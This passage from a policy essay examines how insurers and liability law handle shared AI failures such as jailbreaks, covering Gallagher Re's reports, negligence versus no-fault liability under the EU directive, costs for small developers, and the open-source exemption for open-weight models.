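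An insurer can also protect itself by excluding losses caused by AI, but the deployer then bears those losses, and so do its customers if it can't pay. An unclear exclusion may be worse, because a deployer could think it is covered until it makes a claim.

### What the insurance industry has reported

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, has published two reports on these problems in 2026. *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, published in March and produced with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others, argued that traditional policies may not fully recognise the new liabilities that AI creates, according to the trade article *Gallagher Re* (2026). The broker warned that faults in widely used models could lead to claims in several industries at once, Reinsurance News reports. An insurer can spread its hurricane risk by covering buildings in several regions, since a hurricane mostly damages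 one, but covering deployers in more countries wouldn't spread the risk of a faulty model if they all used it.

Insurers have begun to sell separate AI policies and endorsements (amendments to existing policies), according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. These can clarify what an insurer will pay for, but they don't reduce the total it would owe after a shared failure unless it also limits how many policies it sells to users of each model.

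Gallagher Re's June report, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, discusses how insurers can price risks from models they can't examine. Its main example is the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos, according to *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026). The report also argues that existing tests were not designed for insurance and measure performance more than behaviour in real use (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*).

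Lack of access is a smaller problem when insuring the 300 deployers, because an insurer could test their finished products without seeing inside the model. It could run a set of known jailbreaks against each assistant and check whether it could make a payment without confirmation. These tests would help the insurer compare deployers, but it would learn much less about the chance of a new jailbreak that works on all of them, which is the figure it most needs.

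Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, has warned that developers who chase the same narrow benchmarks may make their models more alike and increase "concentration risk". Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* compares this risk to an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025, which reportedly cost between $5 billion and $15 billion. The outage is good evidence that depending on one supplier can be expensive, but it gives little idea of what a jailbreak would cost, because an outage stops every customer's service automatically, while thieves have to attack each product. Gallagher Re earns money by arranging cover, so it benefits when insurers worry about large shared losses, though its reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

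### Liability and records of known flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fear of lawsuits may lead developers to ignore reports of jailbreaks. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". The worry is reasonable under American negligence law, because a record can show that the company knew about a danger and did nothing.

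There is little evidence that developers behave this way. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 shows that it cares about liability, but not that it avoids records. A report could also go unanswered because the safety team is overworked. And ignoring a report is legally risky, because the researcher still has a copy and a jury may see the silence as carelessness.

The EU directive gives developers less to gain from ignorance. Victims don't have to prove what the company knew, and if the company withholds evidence, courts presume its product was defective. A developer can't hand over the results of tests it never ran, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and keep records. The objection is therefore much stronger against negligence liability than against liability without fault.

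American legislators could keep negligence as the standard for liability and still protect honest reporting. They could stop plaintiffs from using a jailbreak report as evidence, but only if the developer acknowledged it promptly, warned affected deployers and fixed the problem within a set time. Victims would lose some useful evidence, but fewer people should be harmed.

### Liability and large firms

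Small developers would find liability harder to bear because they spread the cost of safeguards over fewer deployers. A €200,000 classifier costs about €670 per deployer when it protects 300 of them, but €20,000 when it protects ten. Deployers may also prefer a developer that is rich enough to pay claims. Liability could therefore push more products onto the same few models and make shared failures larger.

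Liability would be a real cost for small developers, but exempting them would leave the danger from their models in place and move the cost to their customers, who may not know how weak the safeguards are. Several small developers could share the cost of a classifier, or buy one from a specialist. If a small developer can't protect a model well enough to let it make payments, deployers may do better to use it only for tasks where a jailbreak would do little harm.

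Stanciuc reports that in the October debate, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to faulty electronics. Nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, she said, and its maker has to pay for the damage. The comparison is fair for a product that fails in ordinary use, but it fits a jailbreak less well, because a jailbreak is the work of an intelligent attacker who can succeed even when the company has taken good care. Sharing liability with deployers, who can limit what a successful attacker gains, deals with this better than holding only the model's developer liable.

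### Liability and open-weight models

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the original developer, is liable for the software's defects.

An open-weight model may not qualify for this exemption. The directive's preamble describes exempt software as having openly shared source code and being free for anyone to use, change and pass on. Some developers release a model's parameters but not the code and data behind them, or restrict how people may use the model. A developer that gives a model away while selling hosted access to it may also be acting commercially. Courts will have to decide whether the exemption covers these models.

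Even if a Chinese developer were liable, a European customer might find it hard to collect damages. The directive lets people claim from an EU importer when the manufacturer is abroad, but when a deployer downloads the model itself, there may be no separate importer, so the deployer would often bear the loss alone.

This still gives the deployer a reason to be careful. If 30 of the 300 deployers ran their own copies of Kimi, each could face the full €100,000 with nobody to share it. They would have to add a classifier, limit what the assistant can do, or rent a better-protected model. Liability can therefore make products built on open-weight models safer even if the developer is not held liable.

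Deployer liability does almost nothing to stop people who download a model to get dangerous information, because they run it themselves, without a deployer. Making the developer liable might discourage it from releasing such models, with some harm to the researchers and small firms that rely on them. But it wouldn't remove the copies people already have, and a developer with no business or property in Europe could ignore a European court's judgment.
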